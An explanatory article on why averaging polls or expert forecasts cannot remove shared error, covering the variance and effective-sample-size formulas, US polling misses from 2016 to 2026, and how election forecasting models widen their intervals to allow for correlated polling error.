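# Widening forecast intervals for shared bias, from election polls to expert surveys of AI timelines

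## Why averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares

A pooled forecast combines many forecasts into one, usually by taking their mean or median. News organisations pool election polls, economists pool the predictions of professional forecasters, and researchers pool experts' estimates of when a technology will arrive, such as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Pooling works because individual errors partly cancel, but an error shared by all the polls or experts remains, however many are pooled. Forecasters who account for shared error give wider intervals than the number of respondents alone would justify, and they usually base the extra width on how far past forecasts missed.

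Sampling error comes from asking a random sample rather than everyone. In a race near 50%, an election poll of 800 respondents has a sampling standard error of about 1.8 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 800), which gives a 95% interval of about ±3.5 points. Averaging 20 such polls divides the standard error by the square root of 20, to about 0.4 points, and shrinks the interval to about ±0.8 points.

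Now suppose that all 20 polls also miss by the same unknown amount, perhaps because they all misjudge who will vote, and that this shared error has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. That size is realistic. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018) put the average absolute error common to polls of the same election at about 2 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.5 if such errors follow a normal distribution. With this shared error, the 95% interval for the average becomes about ±5.0 points, and 2,000 polls would narrow it only to ±4.9.

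### The variance formula

The arithmetic follows from splitting each answer into parts:

answer = truth + shared error + individual error

The shared error is the same for every poll or expert in the group. Each poll or expert also has an individual error, which for a poll is largely sampling error. We assume that the individual errors average zero, have variance σ², and are independent of one another and of the shared error. We write τ² for the variance the shared error would have across many elections or surveys, and assume for now that it also averages zero.

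Every answer contains the same truth and the same shared error, so averaging n answers leaves both as they were. It replaces the individual errors with their mean, which has variance σ²/n. Variances of independent terms add, and so:

total variance = σ²/n + τ²

In the polling example, the two terms are 3.1/20 and 6.25, which add up to about 6.4. The square root is 2.53 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives an interval of ±5.0 points. The first term goes to zero as n grows, but the second does not depend on n, so it sets a floor under the error of the average.

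Switching from the mean to a more robust rule does not remove a shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, note that a shared error passes unchanged through any rule whose result rises by some amount when every input rises by that amount. The median and the trimmed mean both have this property. They had 15 open-weight language models answer 529 Fermi problems (questions that call for an order-of-magnitude estimate) about 350 times each. The error that a model repeated on every attempt at a question accounted for a median of 91% of the variance. Pooling 30 answers from one model reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer, whereas answers unbiased on each question would have allowed a 74–79% reduction. Thirty samples from one model are an extreme case of shared error, so the 1.7% figure should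 not be used to estimate the benefit of pooling answers from a panel of people.

Majority votes on yes-or-no questions are a partial exception. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical preprint on groups of problem-solvers, proves that a majority vote still converges on the right answer if shared circumstances never push the members below a 50% chance of being right. In that case, according to the preprint, correlation only slows the convergence. If shared circumstances can sometimes push the whole group below 50%, some error remains no matter how many members are added. There is no comparable exception for a vote share, a price or a date, because any shared error moves the average directly.

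### How many independent experts a panel is worth

With experts it is often more convenient to work with the correlation between their errors, written ρ. In the model above, ρ is the shared part of one expert's error variance: τ² divided by (σ² + τ²). Let V be the whole variance, σ² + τ². The average of n experts then has error variance ρV + (1 − ρ)V/n, which rearranges to V[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The average of m fully independent experts would have variance V/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, the count of independent experts who would carry as much information as the actual panel:

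effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If n experts have equally variable errors and every pair of errors has the same positive correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. With 1,000 experts and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1,000/200.8, or about 5. Clemen and Winkler derived this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), paying special attention to normally distributed errors, and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

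| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.90 | 16.81 | 19.63 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 9.91 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.2, going from 100 experts to 1,000 adds the equivalent of less than a fifth of one independent expert. The errors of the 20 polls in the opening example have a correlation of two-thirds, so together the polls are as informative as about one and a half independent polls.

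Correlations of that size occur in practice. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) estimated them for the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly panel that now has around 40 members. Forecasters' errors correlated at about 0.8 for output growth and 0.6 for inflation, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five to ten forecasters.

For simple averages, the formula holds even when some pairs of experts are more correlated than others, provided it uses the average variance and the average covariance. Diebold and colleagues proved that it then gives the exact expected squared error of a k-person average, taken over all possible groups of k. More elaborate weighting is less robust. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) showed in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that Clemen and Winkler's algebra gives bizarre results as the covariances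 approach singularity, the point at which one expert's errors are an exact combination of the others'.

Experts who work separately can still make correlated errors because they rely on overlapping evidence, and shared training and methods add to the overlap. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models each expert's opinion as a weighted average of several cues, such as medical test results or past stock prices, plus random noise. In this model, the correlation between experts depends heavily on the correlation between the cues. Even if two experts each relied on a single, different cue, their opinions would correlate as strongly as those two cues do, leaving the noise aside.

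Broomell and Budescu cite correlations between forecasters' opinions ranging from 0.60, among *Time* magazine staff who forecast the magazine's page sales, to 0.84–0.97 in sports forecasting. But opinions can correlate simply because everyone is tracking the truth, and perfect forecasters would agree perfectly. The formula uses the correlation between errors, which can be computed only when the outcomes are known.

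### Why a survey cannot reveal its own shared error

Suppose that 1,000 experts estimate the year of a future event. Their answers have a standard deviation of 20 years, and the error they share has a standard deviation of 10 years. The correlation between any two experts' errors is then 10²/(20² + 10²), or 0.2, so the panel's average is about as accurate as the average of five experts with independent errors. An analyst who has only the answers will compute a standard error of 20/√1,000, or about 0.6 years, and report a 95% interval of ±1.2 years around the average.

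That interval is correct for the average opinion. It gives the range in which the average would probably fall if every expert in the same population had replied. An interval for the year in which the event actually happens must also allow for the shared error, and comes to about ±20 years. Shared error here includes anything that all the experts failed to foresee, even if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Bootstrap intervals, which an analyst obtains by resampling the respondents, are also intervals for the average opinion.

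The analyst could not detect the missing 10 years from the 1,000 answers. Adding 15 years to every answer would move the average by 15 years but leave the standard deviation, the interquartile range and the standard error unchanged. Disagreement between respondents therefore does not measure shared error. It is also different from the uncertainty each respondent would state. Nor does growing agreement show that the shared error has shrunk. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of language models read one another's answers and revise their own, three rounds of debate reduced the spread within teams by 93% but barely changed the error common to each model's answers.

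An analyst needs outcomes to estimate shared error. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues write that separating bias from variance with any precision requires a large number of surveys and results, "not merely a large number of respondents in an individual survey". Elections provide both. In the simplest calculation, the analyst subtracts each past election's result from the average of its polls. The difference is that election's shared error plus a small amount of sampling error. To estimate τ², the analyst averages the squared differences and subtracts the part due to sampling error.

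A single past election is not enough to estimate how widely the shared error varies, because it gives only one draw of that error. If shared errors are normal and independent from one occasion to the next, an estimate of their standard deviation from k past outcomes has a relative standard error of roughly 1/√(2k), or 22% with ten outcomes and 7% with a hundred. Polls can be compared with the results of hundreds of past elections. Many questions put to experts have no outcomes to compare with the answers, so the analyst has to rely on outside evidence, such as the record of similar forecasts or a comparison between the respondents and the population they are supposed to represent. This evidence can suggest a plausible size for the shared error, but the analyst has to judge which past cases are similar enough to count.

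### Coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. With 95% intervals, about one outcome in twenty should fall outside. Coverage is the most direct check on whether a forecaster has allowed enough for shared error.

Averaging polls makes the forecast more accurate but its conventional interval much less reliable. In the polling example, an interval of ±0.8 points around an average with a true standard deviation of 2.5 points would contain the result about 24% of the time. A single poll's interval of ±3.5 points would contain it 74% of the time. The single poll's interval is less misleading because it is already wide, so the shared error is smaller relative to it. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found a similar coverage rate, 73%, for actual Senate polls.

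Coverage has limits as a test. One miss is weak evidence against a forecaster who states 95% intervals, and a run of hits may only mean that the intervals are too wide to be useful. An interval from 0% to 100%, for example, would contain every election result. It also takes many outcomes to tell 95% coverage from, say, 85%, because ten forecasts would often produce two or fewer misses in either case.

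### When to widen and when to shift

A forecaster who suspects a shared error can widen the interval around the same centre or shift the centre. The choice depends mainly on whether she has good reason to think she knows the sign of the error.

In election polls, the forecaster usually does not know which party a shared error will favour. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that errors centred approximately on zero across all the elections they examined, with no consistent lean toward either party. She can therefore use past misses to estimate roughly how large the next shared error may be, but not its direction. Widening the interval is the right response, as in the ±5.0 example above.

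Suppose instead that in ten past elections the polls overstated one party by an average of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the cause still operates, she should subtract 3 points from that party's share. But this does not remove the variation between elections, and it adds a new error, because the average bias estimated from ten elections has a standard error of 0.8 points. Adding the variances (0.16 for sampling, 6.25 for the variation between elections and 0.63 for the uncertain correction) gives a standard deviation of about 2.7 points and an interval of ±5.2. The interval should be somewhat wider still, because the 2.5 is also only a rough estimate from ten elections.

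If she had widened the interval around the old centre instead, she would have had to allow for typical misses of 3.9 points, and the interval would have been about ±7.7. Shifting is clearly better here if the bias persists, but that is often doubtful. Pollsters have strong reasons to notice and correct a consistent lean, and if they have already done so, the forecaster's own correction puts the centre 3 points off. When limited evidence suggests a bias, a partial shift with extra widening is a reasonable compromise, though how far to shift is again a matter of judgement.

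In the language-model experiment, Fortuna and Bertalanič tested shifting directly by fitting a linear correction to questions with known answers and applying it to other questions. The correction removed the models' overall bias, but their shared errors still varied as much from one question to the next.

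## How large the shared error in election polls has been

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with the outcomes of 608 US races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014, counting each state's presidential contest as a separate race. All the polls ended in the last three weeks of the campaign. They left out House races because pollsters cover only a small, unrepresentative subset of them. To measure each poll's error, they took the Republican share of the two-party vote in the poll, which ignores undecided respondents and supporters of other candidates, and subtracted the share the Republican won.

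The root mean square of these differences was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what reported margins of error imply. The error in state-level presidential polls was fairly close to what random sampling would produce, but the error in polls for senator and governor was nearly twice what sampling would produce.

| Office | Polls | Races | Root mean square error (points) | Expected from sampling alone (points) | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average absolute shared error (points) |
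|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 1,646 | 241 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 1,079 | 188 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President | 1,496 | 179 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that presidential polls may be more accurate because turnout is easier to predict in those races, and because pollsters may put more resources into them. Late changes in voters' preferences seem to explain little of the excess error. In a second set of 7,040 polls from the last 100 days of 314 races, the error was about the same a month before the election as a week before.

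Weighting explains part of the excess error. Pollsters weight their respondents to match the population in age, education and other traits, which makes the estimates noisier, but most report margins as if they had drawn a simple random sample. For some leading polls, a proper correction would raise the standard error by 30%. The same correction would raise the benchmark for Senate polls from 2.0 to 2.6 points, leaving √(3.7² − 2.6²), or about 2.6 points, unexplained. Gelman, a co-author of the study, likewise puts nonsampling error at about the size of sampling error, on average, in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting* (2021).

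### Telling shared error from scatter

If a single poll overstates a candidate by 4 points, that poll alone can't show whether the whole industry made the same error or the poll was just unlucky. The error is shared if other polls of the same race also cluster around a 4-point overstatement, and specific to the first poll if they scatter around the true result.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues averaged the polls of each race and measured how far each average fell from the result. They then simulated unbiased polls with twice the variance of a simple random sample by halving the number of respondents. The real averages were still visibly more spread out than the simulated ones, especially in races for senator and governor.

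Extra variance could not reproduce the data because averaging polls reduces independent errors. Senate races had about seven polls each. With doubled variance, one simulated poll has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and an average of seven has a standard deviation of 1.1. Even if independent scatter accounted for the entire 3.7-point error of single Senate polls, a seven-poll average would have a standard deviation of only 1.4 points and would miss by about 1.1 points on average, compared with the average shared error of 2.1 points that the researchers estimated.

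That estimate comes from a model in which each poll result is a random draw from a normal distribution. The mean of the distribution, p, and its variance are:

logit(p) = logit(v) + α + βt

variance = p(1 − p)/n + ω²

*Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, illustrates the notation with a poll of 609 people in Tennessee dated 19 October 2012. For that poll, the terms have the following meanings:

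- v is the Republican share of Tennessee's two-party vote in the 2012 presidential election. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(v/(1 − v)), and using it keeps the expected poll result between 0% and 100%.
- α is the shared error on election day, with one value for all polls of the race. An α of 0.1 would turn a true 50% into an expected poll result of about 52.5%.
- βt lets the shared error drift in a straight line over time. Here t is the number of days before the election, which is 18 for this poll.
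- p(1 − p)/n is ordinary sampling variance. With 609 respondents, it gives a standard deviation of about 2.0 points.
- ω² is the excess variance, the scatter among polls of the same race beyond what sampling produces. (Shirani-Mehr and colleagues call it τ², the symbol used earlier for the variance of the shared error.)

The split between bias and variance depends partly on the modeller's choices. If one firm always leans toward Republicans, for example, this model counts the lean as excess variance, but a model with a separate term for each firm would count it as bias.

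Many races have only a few polls, so the researchers assumed that the values of α for different races come from a common normal distribution. The estimate for a race with two polls therefore also uses information from other races. As a check, they fitted the model to simulated random samples with no bias. The estimated average absolute bias was 0.2 points, so the method itself creates only a small part of the 1.2 to 2.3 points found in real polls. Changing the prior assumptions made little difference.

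If shared errors are roughly normal, an average size of 2.1 points corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Shared error then makes up about half of the error variance of a Senate poll, so the errors of two polls of the same Senate race have a correlation of about 0.5. By the formula for the effective number, averaging any number of such polls is no more accurate than averaging about two independent ones. For presidential polls, the correlation is about 0.36 and the limit is a little under three.

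Tierney and Volfovsky (2023), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, object to the assumption that opinion drifts in a straight line. When opinion moves unevenly, a straight-line model counts departures from the line as polling error. They instead model true preferences as a daily random walk that ends at the election result, so early polls count for less when opinion is volatile. In Pennsylvania in 2008, early polls showed large Republican support. As Tierney and Volfovsky added earlier polls to the data, the straight-line model estimated a bias toward the Democrat, a model without drift estimated a bias toward the Republican, and the random-walk estimate stayed about the same.

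Across all races, they found that straight-line estimates of shared error were too extreme by about 10% for president and 25% for senator. Correcting for this would reduce the Senate figure from 2.1 points to roughly 1.7. The correction matters for judging pollsters, but an interval for the election result should not shrink by the full amount, because it also has to allow for late shifts in opinion.

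### What polls of the same race have in common

Pollsters use similar methods to find respondents, so they tend to miss the same hard-to-reach groups. For example, telephone surveys miss people without a telephone, whichever firm conducts them.

People who answer polls also differ from those who do not. Gelman notes that response rates are typically below 10%, and that supporters of a candidate who is doing well are more likely to respond, which exaggerates swings in the polls. Weighting corrects only for the traits that pollsters include. Because firms make similar corrections, their polls share the errors that remain. In 2020, even polls that adjusted for party registration, party identification or past vote were off by about 2 points on average.

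Finally, pollsters must predict who will vote. Their screens for likely voters are similar, so an unexpected surge in one group's turnout affects all the polls, and it can affect several races in a state. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that shared errors within a state correlated at 0.45 between races for governor and senator, 0.50 between president and senator, and 0.39 between governor and president.

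Falling response rates alone do not seem to have increased shared error. The average poll response rate fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012, but the size of the shared error showed no consistent trend. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that weighting corrects the worst effects of nonresponse but does little to address uncertainty about who will vote.

Gelman doubts two other popular explanations of the 2020 miss, that voters swung at the last minute and that "shy" Trump voters lied to pollsters. Polarisation left few voters who might switch, and Trump supporters who claimed to prefer Biden would have made their own candidate look weaker.

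### Why doubling the margin of error is not a general rule

Joshua Clinton, a political scientist who chaired a review of the 2020 polls, tells his students to "at least double" any margin of error, according to Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, 'Margin of Error' Gets New Scrutiny*. Doubling is reasonable for a single US election poll of ordinary size but far too little for an average of many polls. In the earlier example of 20 polls, the total error was more than six times the sampling error.

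Statisticians discussing the result in 2026 objected more broadly that the factor of two does not carry over to other kinds of survey. A small, carefully designed random sample often has a smaller total error than a huge survey of volunteers, even though its reported margin is larger. Suppose an online survey of 100,000 volunteers is off by 2.5 points because of who chose to take part. Its nominal margin is ±0.3 points, and doubling that to ±0.6 still leaves it much smaller than the actual error.

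According to an identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018, the ratio of total error to nominal sampling error is approximately r√(N − n), where N is the population size and n is the number of respondents. The term r is the typical size of the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part in the survey and giving a particular answer. In a true random sample, r is about 1/√N, so the ratio is about 1. A correlation of 0.001 doubles the error in a state with 4 million voters and multiplies it by 12 in a country with 150 million.

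An analyst should therefore carry over an amount of shared error rather than a multiplier, and only between surveys with similar sources of error. *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* proposes another approach, a "total margin of error" based on the largest mean square error that nonresponse could produce. This margin depends heavily on how much nonrespondents could plausibly differ from respondents. If 10% of people respond and split evenly between two candidates, and the analyst assumes nothing about the rest, a candidate's true share could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Past misses are useful because they show how much error remained after pollsters made their usual corrections.

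### The record from 2016 to 2026

Reviews of polling usually report errors on the margin between the two parties, which are twice as large as errors in one party's share of the two-party vote. A poll that overstates one candidate by 2 points understates the other by 2, so it gets the margin wrong by 4. The average shared error between 1998 and 2014, about 2 points in one party's share, therefore equals about 4 points on the margin.

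The 2016–2024 figures below come from the *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body. They average polls for all offices in the last two weeks of each campaign. The 2026 figure is only roughly comparable because it is a preliminary average over 27 races, from Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026).

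| Election | Average error on the margin (points) | Party the polls overstated | Average absolute error of single polls (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.1 | Democrats | 5.2 |
| 2018 | 0.1 | Democrats | – |
| 2020 | 4.6 | Democrats | 5.3 |
| 2022 | 0.6 | Republicans | – |
| 2024 | 2.7 | Democrats | 3.3 |
| 2026 | about 4 | Republicans | – |

In 2016, the polls erred mainly at the state level. AAPOR (2025) finds that national presidential polls overstated Hillary Clinton's margin by 1.0 point, compared with 3.3 points for state-level polls. The 2020 error was more widespread. AAPOR (2022) called it the highest in 40 years for the national popular vote and in at least 20 years for state-level contests.

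State-level presidential polls in 2024 had their smallest average error since 1944, but most of that error was shared. They missed the margin by 3.0 points on average, and their average lean toward the Democrat was 2.6 points. AAPOR found that polls included too few Republicans in Republican-leaning areas, overstated Hispanic support for the Democrats and underestimated turnout among people who had not voted in 2020. The polls also agreed closely with one another. AAPOR found no evidence that firms had adjusted their results to match competitors, and thought that wider use of political variables in sampling and weighting had probably reduced the spread.

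In the November 2026 midterms, the polls missed in the other direction. No full review had appeared by mid-November, but Pew Research Center's first look found that polls had understated the Democrat's margin in 26 of 27 races for senator and governor. The error was almost 9 points in the Senate races in Texas and Georgia, and 4.7 points in the national House vote. In the ten states where Pew's table includes both a Senate and a governor's race, the errors in the two races correlate at about 0.66. Polls missed by 8.9 points for both offices in Texas and by less than 1 point for both in Kansas, but in Minnesota they missed by 4.3 points for senator and only 0.6 for governor.

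In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) calculates that polls underestimated Democrats by an average of 3.5 points over a wider set of races, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998. By his count, only 2020, 1998 and 2016 were worse. He calls this the first overall underestimate of Democrats since 2012, although AAPOR's figures show a small one in 2022.

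Pew says it is too early to identify the causes. Morris mainly blames likely-voter models, especially those that relied most on past voting records. In his own polls, respondents who said they would definitely vote had favoured Kamala Harris over Donald Trump by 5.2 points in 2024. Actual 2026 voters in a separate survey had favoured her by about 5 points, which suggests that his polls reached the right mix of people. This evidence comes largely from one pollster's data, and Morris acknowledges that comparing past votes cannot rule out every kind of nonresponse.

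Pollsters' corrections for earlier misses may have contributed to the 2026 error, a possibility Neal Rothschild (2026) raises in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*. Nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted on party affiliation or past vote. Trump won the two-party vote by 1.5 points that year. Suppose a pollster assumed that 2026 voters had backed him by the same margin, when they had in fact backed Harris by 5 points. Because more than nine in ten voters on each side stayed with their party, that assumption alone would understate the Democratic margin by roughly 6 points.

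Few pollsters would have made the assumption in full, but partial versions could produce a miss of the observed size. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), a digest of the center's research on survey methods, reports that political weighting has made recent polls modestly more accurate. It adds that such weighting can overstate an election's similarity to past ones and might have contributed to the 2026 error.

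### Whether repeated misses show a lasting bias

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found errors centred on zero, but polls then overstated Democrats in three presidential elections in a row. Using data up to 2020, Tierney and Volfovsky found no systematic lean across state-level contests as a whole, but found that polls overstated Democratic support by about 2 points of vote share in the 2016 and 2020 presidential races. AAPOR calls such a run historically rare, and adds that polls have underestimated each party about equally often since the 1930s. The run is not strong evidence by itself, because if the direction were a coin toss each time, three consecutive elections would all err in the same direction one time in four.

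The earlier finding of zero average bias is also less certain than 4,221 polls might suggest. Polls in different states tend to miss in the same direction in a given year, so the sample is closer to nine independent observations, one per national election year, than to thousands. The errors from 2016 to 2026 imply that the nationwide part of the shared error has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points of vote share. With that much variation, nine elections would determine the average bias only to within about ±1 point.

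An average error of zero over many elections could also hide a bias that appears only under certain conditions. In the three elections with Trump on the ballot, polls overstated the Democratic margin by an average of 3.5 points, while the errors in 2018 and 2022 were close to zero. AAPOR links this pattern to the difficulty of reaching and modelling parts of the Republican electorate when Trump is running. This explanation is plausible, but three elections are too few to establish it.

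In the five elections before the 2026 midterms, polls overstated the Democratic margin by an average of 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.0. In 2026 they understated it by about 4 points, so a forecaster who had shifted them 2 points toward Republicans would have missed by about 6. Including 2026 lowers the average overstatement to 1.0 point and raises its standard error to about 1.3. This record is therefore a strong reason to widen forecast intervals but a weak one to shift every election forecast toward Republicans.

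Knowing a specific cause of error might still justify shifting a forecast. Morris warned in September 2026 that polls might be underestimating Democrats because of how pollsters adjusted their samples to be politically representative. He got the direction right by examining current methods, although the average past error was in the opposite direction.

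## How election forecasting models allow for shared polling error

Widening an interval for shared error also changes each candidate's chance of winning. Suppose the 20 polls in the earlier example give a candidate an average of 51.5% of the two-party vote. With sampling error alone, the average has a standard error of 0.4 points, so she is 3.8 standard errors above 50% and her probability of winning is above 99.9%. If the forecaster adds a shared error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the total standard deviation is 2.53 points. She is then only 0.59 standard deviations above 50%, and her probability of winning falls to 72%, although her expected vote share is still 51.5%.

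The best-documented US models belong to two families. One is *The Economist*'s, which Gelman and other statisticians helped build for 2020 and revise for 2024. The other is Nate Silver's, which he built at the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. He kept the rights to it when he left in 2023 and now publishes it in his newsletter, Silver Bulletin. FiveThirtyEight, by then part of ABC News and known as 538, ran a separate model in 2024.

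### From past misses to simulated elections

In outline, a forecaster can turn past misses into a win probability in five steps:

1. She estimates the shared variance from the past misses of polling averages. In the example it is 6.25, the square of 2.5.
2. She splits this variance into a nationwide part and a part that differs between states. If the nationwide error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as the elections from 2016 to 2026 suggest, the state part has one of √(6.25 − 2.25), or 2.0 points.
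3. She correlates the state errors, so that a miss in Michigan usually comes with a similar miss in Wisconsin.
4. A computer draws one nationwide error and a set of state errors, corrects the polling averages by those amounts, and awards each state's electoral votes to the leader.
5. The computer repeats the draw thousands of times. A candidate's win probability is the share of simulated elections that she wins.

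Suppose the candidate polls at 51.5% in three states. In one simulation, the polls overstate her support by 2.0 points nationwide. State-level errors add another 0.8 points to her polled share in the first state, but subtract 0.3 in the second and 1.1 in the third. Her simulated vote shares are 48.7%, 49.8% and 50.6%, so she carries only the third state.

Correlation between states does not change her 72% chance in any one of them, but it greatly changes her chance of winning or losing all three. The table keeps the total error in each state at 2.53 points and varies only how much of it the states share.

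| Source of the 2.5-point shared error | Correlation between states | Loses all three | Wins all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate error in each state | 0 | 2% | 38% |
| Common error of 1.5 points, state errors of 2.0 | 0.35 | 6% | 46% |
| Common error of 2.0 points, state errors of 1.5 | 0.62 | 11% | 53% |
| One error common to all three states | 0.98 | 23% | 68% |

If her opponent needs to win all three states, a model with independent state errors gives him a 2% chance. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.62, which is plausible for neighbouring states with similar voters, his chance is more than five times as large. An error in the correlations can therefore matter more than an error in any single state's polling average.

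### How the published models do it

*The Economist*'s model does not add the error at the end, as the outline above does. It includes the shared error as an unknown quantity and estimates it together with public opinion. Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2026), in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, set out the equations for the 2020 and 2024 versions. For a state poll, the central one is:

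logit(expected Democratic share) = μ + e + α + noise

- μ is true opinion in that state on that day. It follows a random walk, and states with similar populations tend to move together.
- e is the polling error common to all polls of the state in that election. The errors for all the states come from a joint normal distribution with mean zero.
- α collects biases specific to a type of poll, such as the lean of the polling firm, the interview method and the population sampled (registered or likely voters, for instance).

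A national poll enters the model as a weighted average of the states, so it has a weighted average of their errors too.

The modellers start with a matrix of correlations between states, based on how similar the states are in past voting, race, education, age, religion and urban population. They replace any negative correlation with zero, then give the matrix a weight of 0.75 and a uniform national swing a weight of 0.25. If two states have a correlation of 0.4 in the matrix and a uniform swing counts as a correlation of 1, their combined correlation is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25, or 0.55. Han and colleagues call the 0.75 a heuristic and note that nobody has systematically validated this method of building the correlations.

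They varied the weight from 0.51 to 0.99 in a test on data from the 2016 election. The range of electoral-vote totals narrowed as weight shifted from demography to the uniform swing. In the three-state table, by contrast, the extremes become more likely as the states' errors become more alike. The results probably differ because a stronger common movement in the full model also lets polls in one state inform the estimates for all the others, which makes the forecast more certain. A modeller therefore can't assume that raising every correlation will widen the forecast.

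The model also uses "fundamentals", meaning economic growth, presidential approval and past election results, to predict the vote without polls. Allowing for shared error gives the polls less weight relative to this prediction. Suppose the fundamentals point to 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the 20 polls average 51.5%. If the forecaster weights each source by the inverse of its variance, the polls get 98% of the weight if they have only sampling error, but 58% if they also have a 2.5-point shared error. In the second case, the combined estimate is 50.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points and a win probability of about 68%. The interval is narrower than the polls alone would justify only because the forecaster also trusts the fundamentals.

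Silver (2024) says in *2024 presidential election model methodology update* that Silver Bulletin's 2024 model is, with a few exceptions, the one FiveThirtyEight ran in 2020. The model bases the correlations between states on demographic, geographic and political data, including religion, which Silver divided into finer categories in 2024. He also made the model give less weight to a poll's sample size, because larger samples had improved accuracy less than sampling theory predicts. One would expect this if much of a poll's error is not sampling error.

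538's modellers similarly predicted the correlation between each pair of states from three measures of similarity. According to the method statement published by Good Morning America, they used the resulting matrix both to let polls in one state move the estimates for similar states and to correlate possible polling bias between states.

Before election day, a model must also allow for voters changing their minds, and the main dispute over the 2024 models was about how much to allow. 538's model allowed for swings as large as those of 1988, when George H. W. Bush overtook Michael Dukakis. *The Economist*'s and Silver's models assumed that swings would stay within the narrow range of recent campaigns, according to *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024). In the running example, allowing for a swing with a standard deviation of 3 points would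 lower the candidate's chance from 72% to 65%.

The allowance for shared polling error remains on election day, even though the allowance for swings has shrunk to zero by then. 538 planned to give polls 98.5% of the weight on the final day and fundamentals 1.5%, and it still simulated how far the polls might miss.

### Why the number of past elections sets the limit

Each election adds only one observation of the nationwide polling error, no matter how many polls were taken. 538 counted about 20 past presidential elections with enough polling to train and test a model.

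Even if all 20 elections are comparable, an estimated standard deviation of 2.5 points has a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 3.6. For the candidate at 51.5%, that range gives win probabilities from 78% down to 66%. If only nine recent elections are comparable, because pollsters worked very differently before then, the interval is 1.7 to 4.6 points and her win probability could be from 80% down to 63%.

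One way to allow for uncertainty about the standard deviation of shared polling error is to average over its plausible values instead of picking one. If the errors are normal with mean zero, and the forecaster starts with little idea of their size, the result is a Student t distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are past elections. It resembles a normal distribution near the centre but has fatter tails, so large errors are more probable. Modellers sometimes choose even fatter tails because the next error may have a cause that was absent from past elections.

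| Polling average | Normal distribution | t with 9 degrees of freedom | t with 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.5% | 72% | 72% | 71% |
| 55.0% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| 57.5% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 97.9% |

All three columns use a scale of 2.53 points. The choice among them hardly matters in a close race, but when the favorite polls at 57.5%, the underdog's chance ranges from about 0.2% to 2.1%. There have been too few elections to show which column is right, because the columns differ mainly in the probability of rare errors.

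A week before the 2020 election, Gelman discussed his own model in *Concerns with our Economist election forecast* (2020) and compared a normal distribution with a t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The probability of a value below three standard units is 99.9% under the normal distribution and 98.0% under the t distribution. He cautioned that changing the error terms inside the model would affect the final forecast less than this comparison suggests, because the model has many other parts. The equations that Han and colleagues give for 2020 and 2024 still use normal distributions for shared error.

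Forecasters have few past results to test a model against, but they can also check how its forecast changes over time. Gelman, Goodrich and Han (2024), in *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election*, note that the expected value of tomorrow's probability should equal today's. A forecast of 90% should therefore later fall to 10% or below at most one time in nine. A model whose forecasts regularly swing this far is overconfident. The check can show that a model allows too little for changes in opinion, but it is much less able to show that a model allows too little for shared polling error, because that error can stay hidden until the votes are counted.

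### The forecasts of 2016 and 2020

The final forecasts in 2016 gave Hillary Clinton a 71% chance of winning at FiveThirtyEight, 85% at the *New York Times*, 98% at HuffPost and about 99% at the Princeton Election Consortium, though they all drew on largely the same polls. If each forecaster had put her 1.5 points of vote share above what she needed to win, these probabilities would imply total standard deviations of about 2.7, 1.4, 0.7 and 0.6 points.

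The real models were not centred on the same estimate, and they differed in other ways, such as how they treated undecided voters. But the most confident forecast's total error of 0.6 points allowed for almost no shared error, even though state polls that year overstated Clinton's vote share by about 1.7 points on average. That would be a miss of nearly three standard deviations for that forecast and about 0.6 standard deviations for FiveThirtyEight's.

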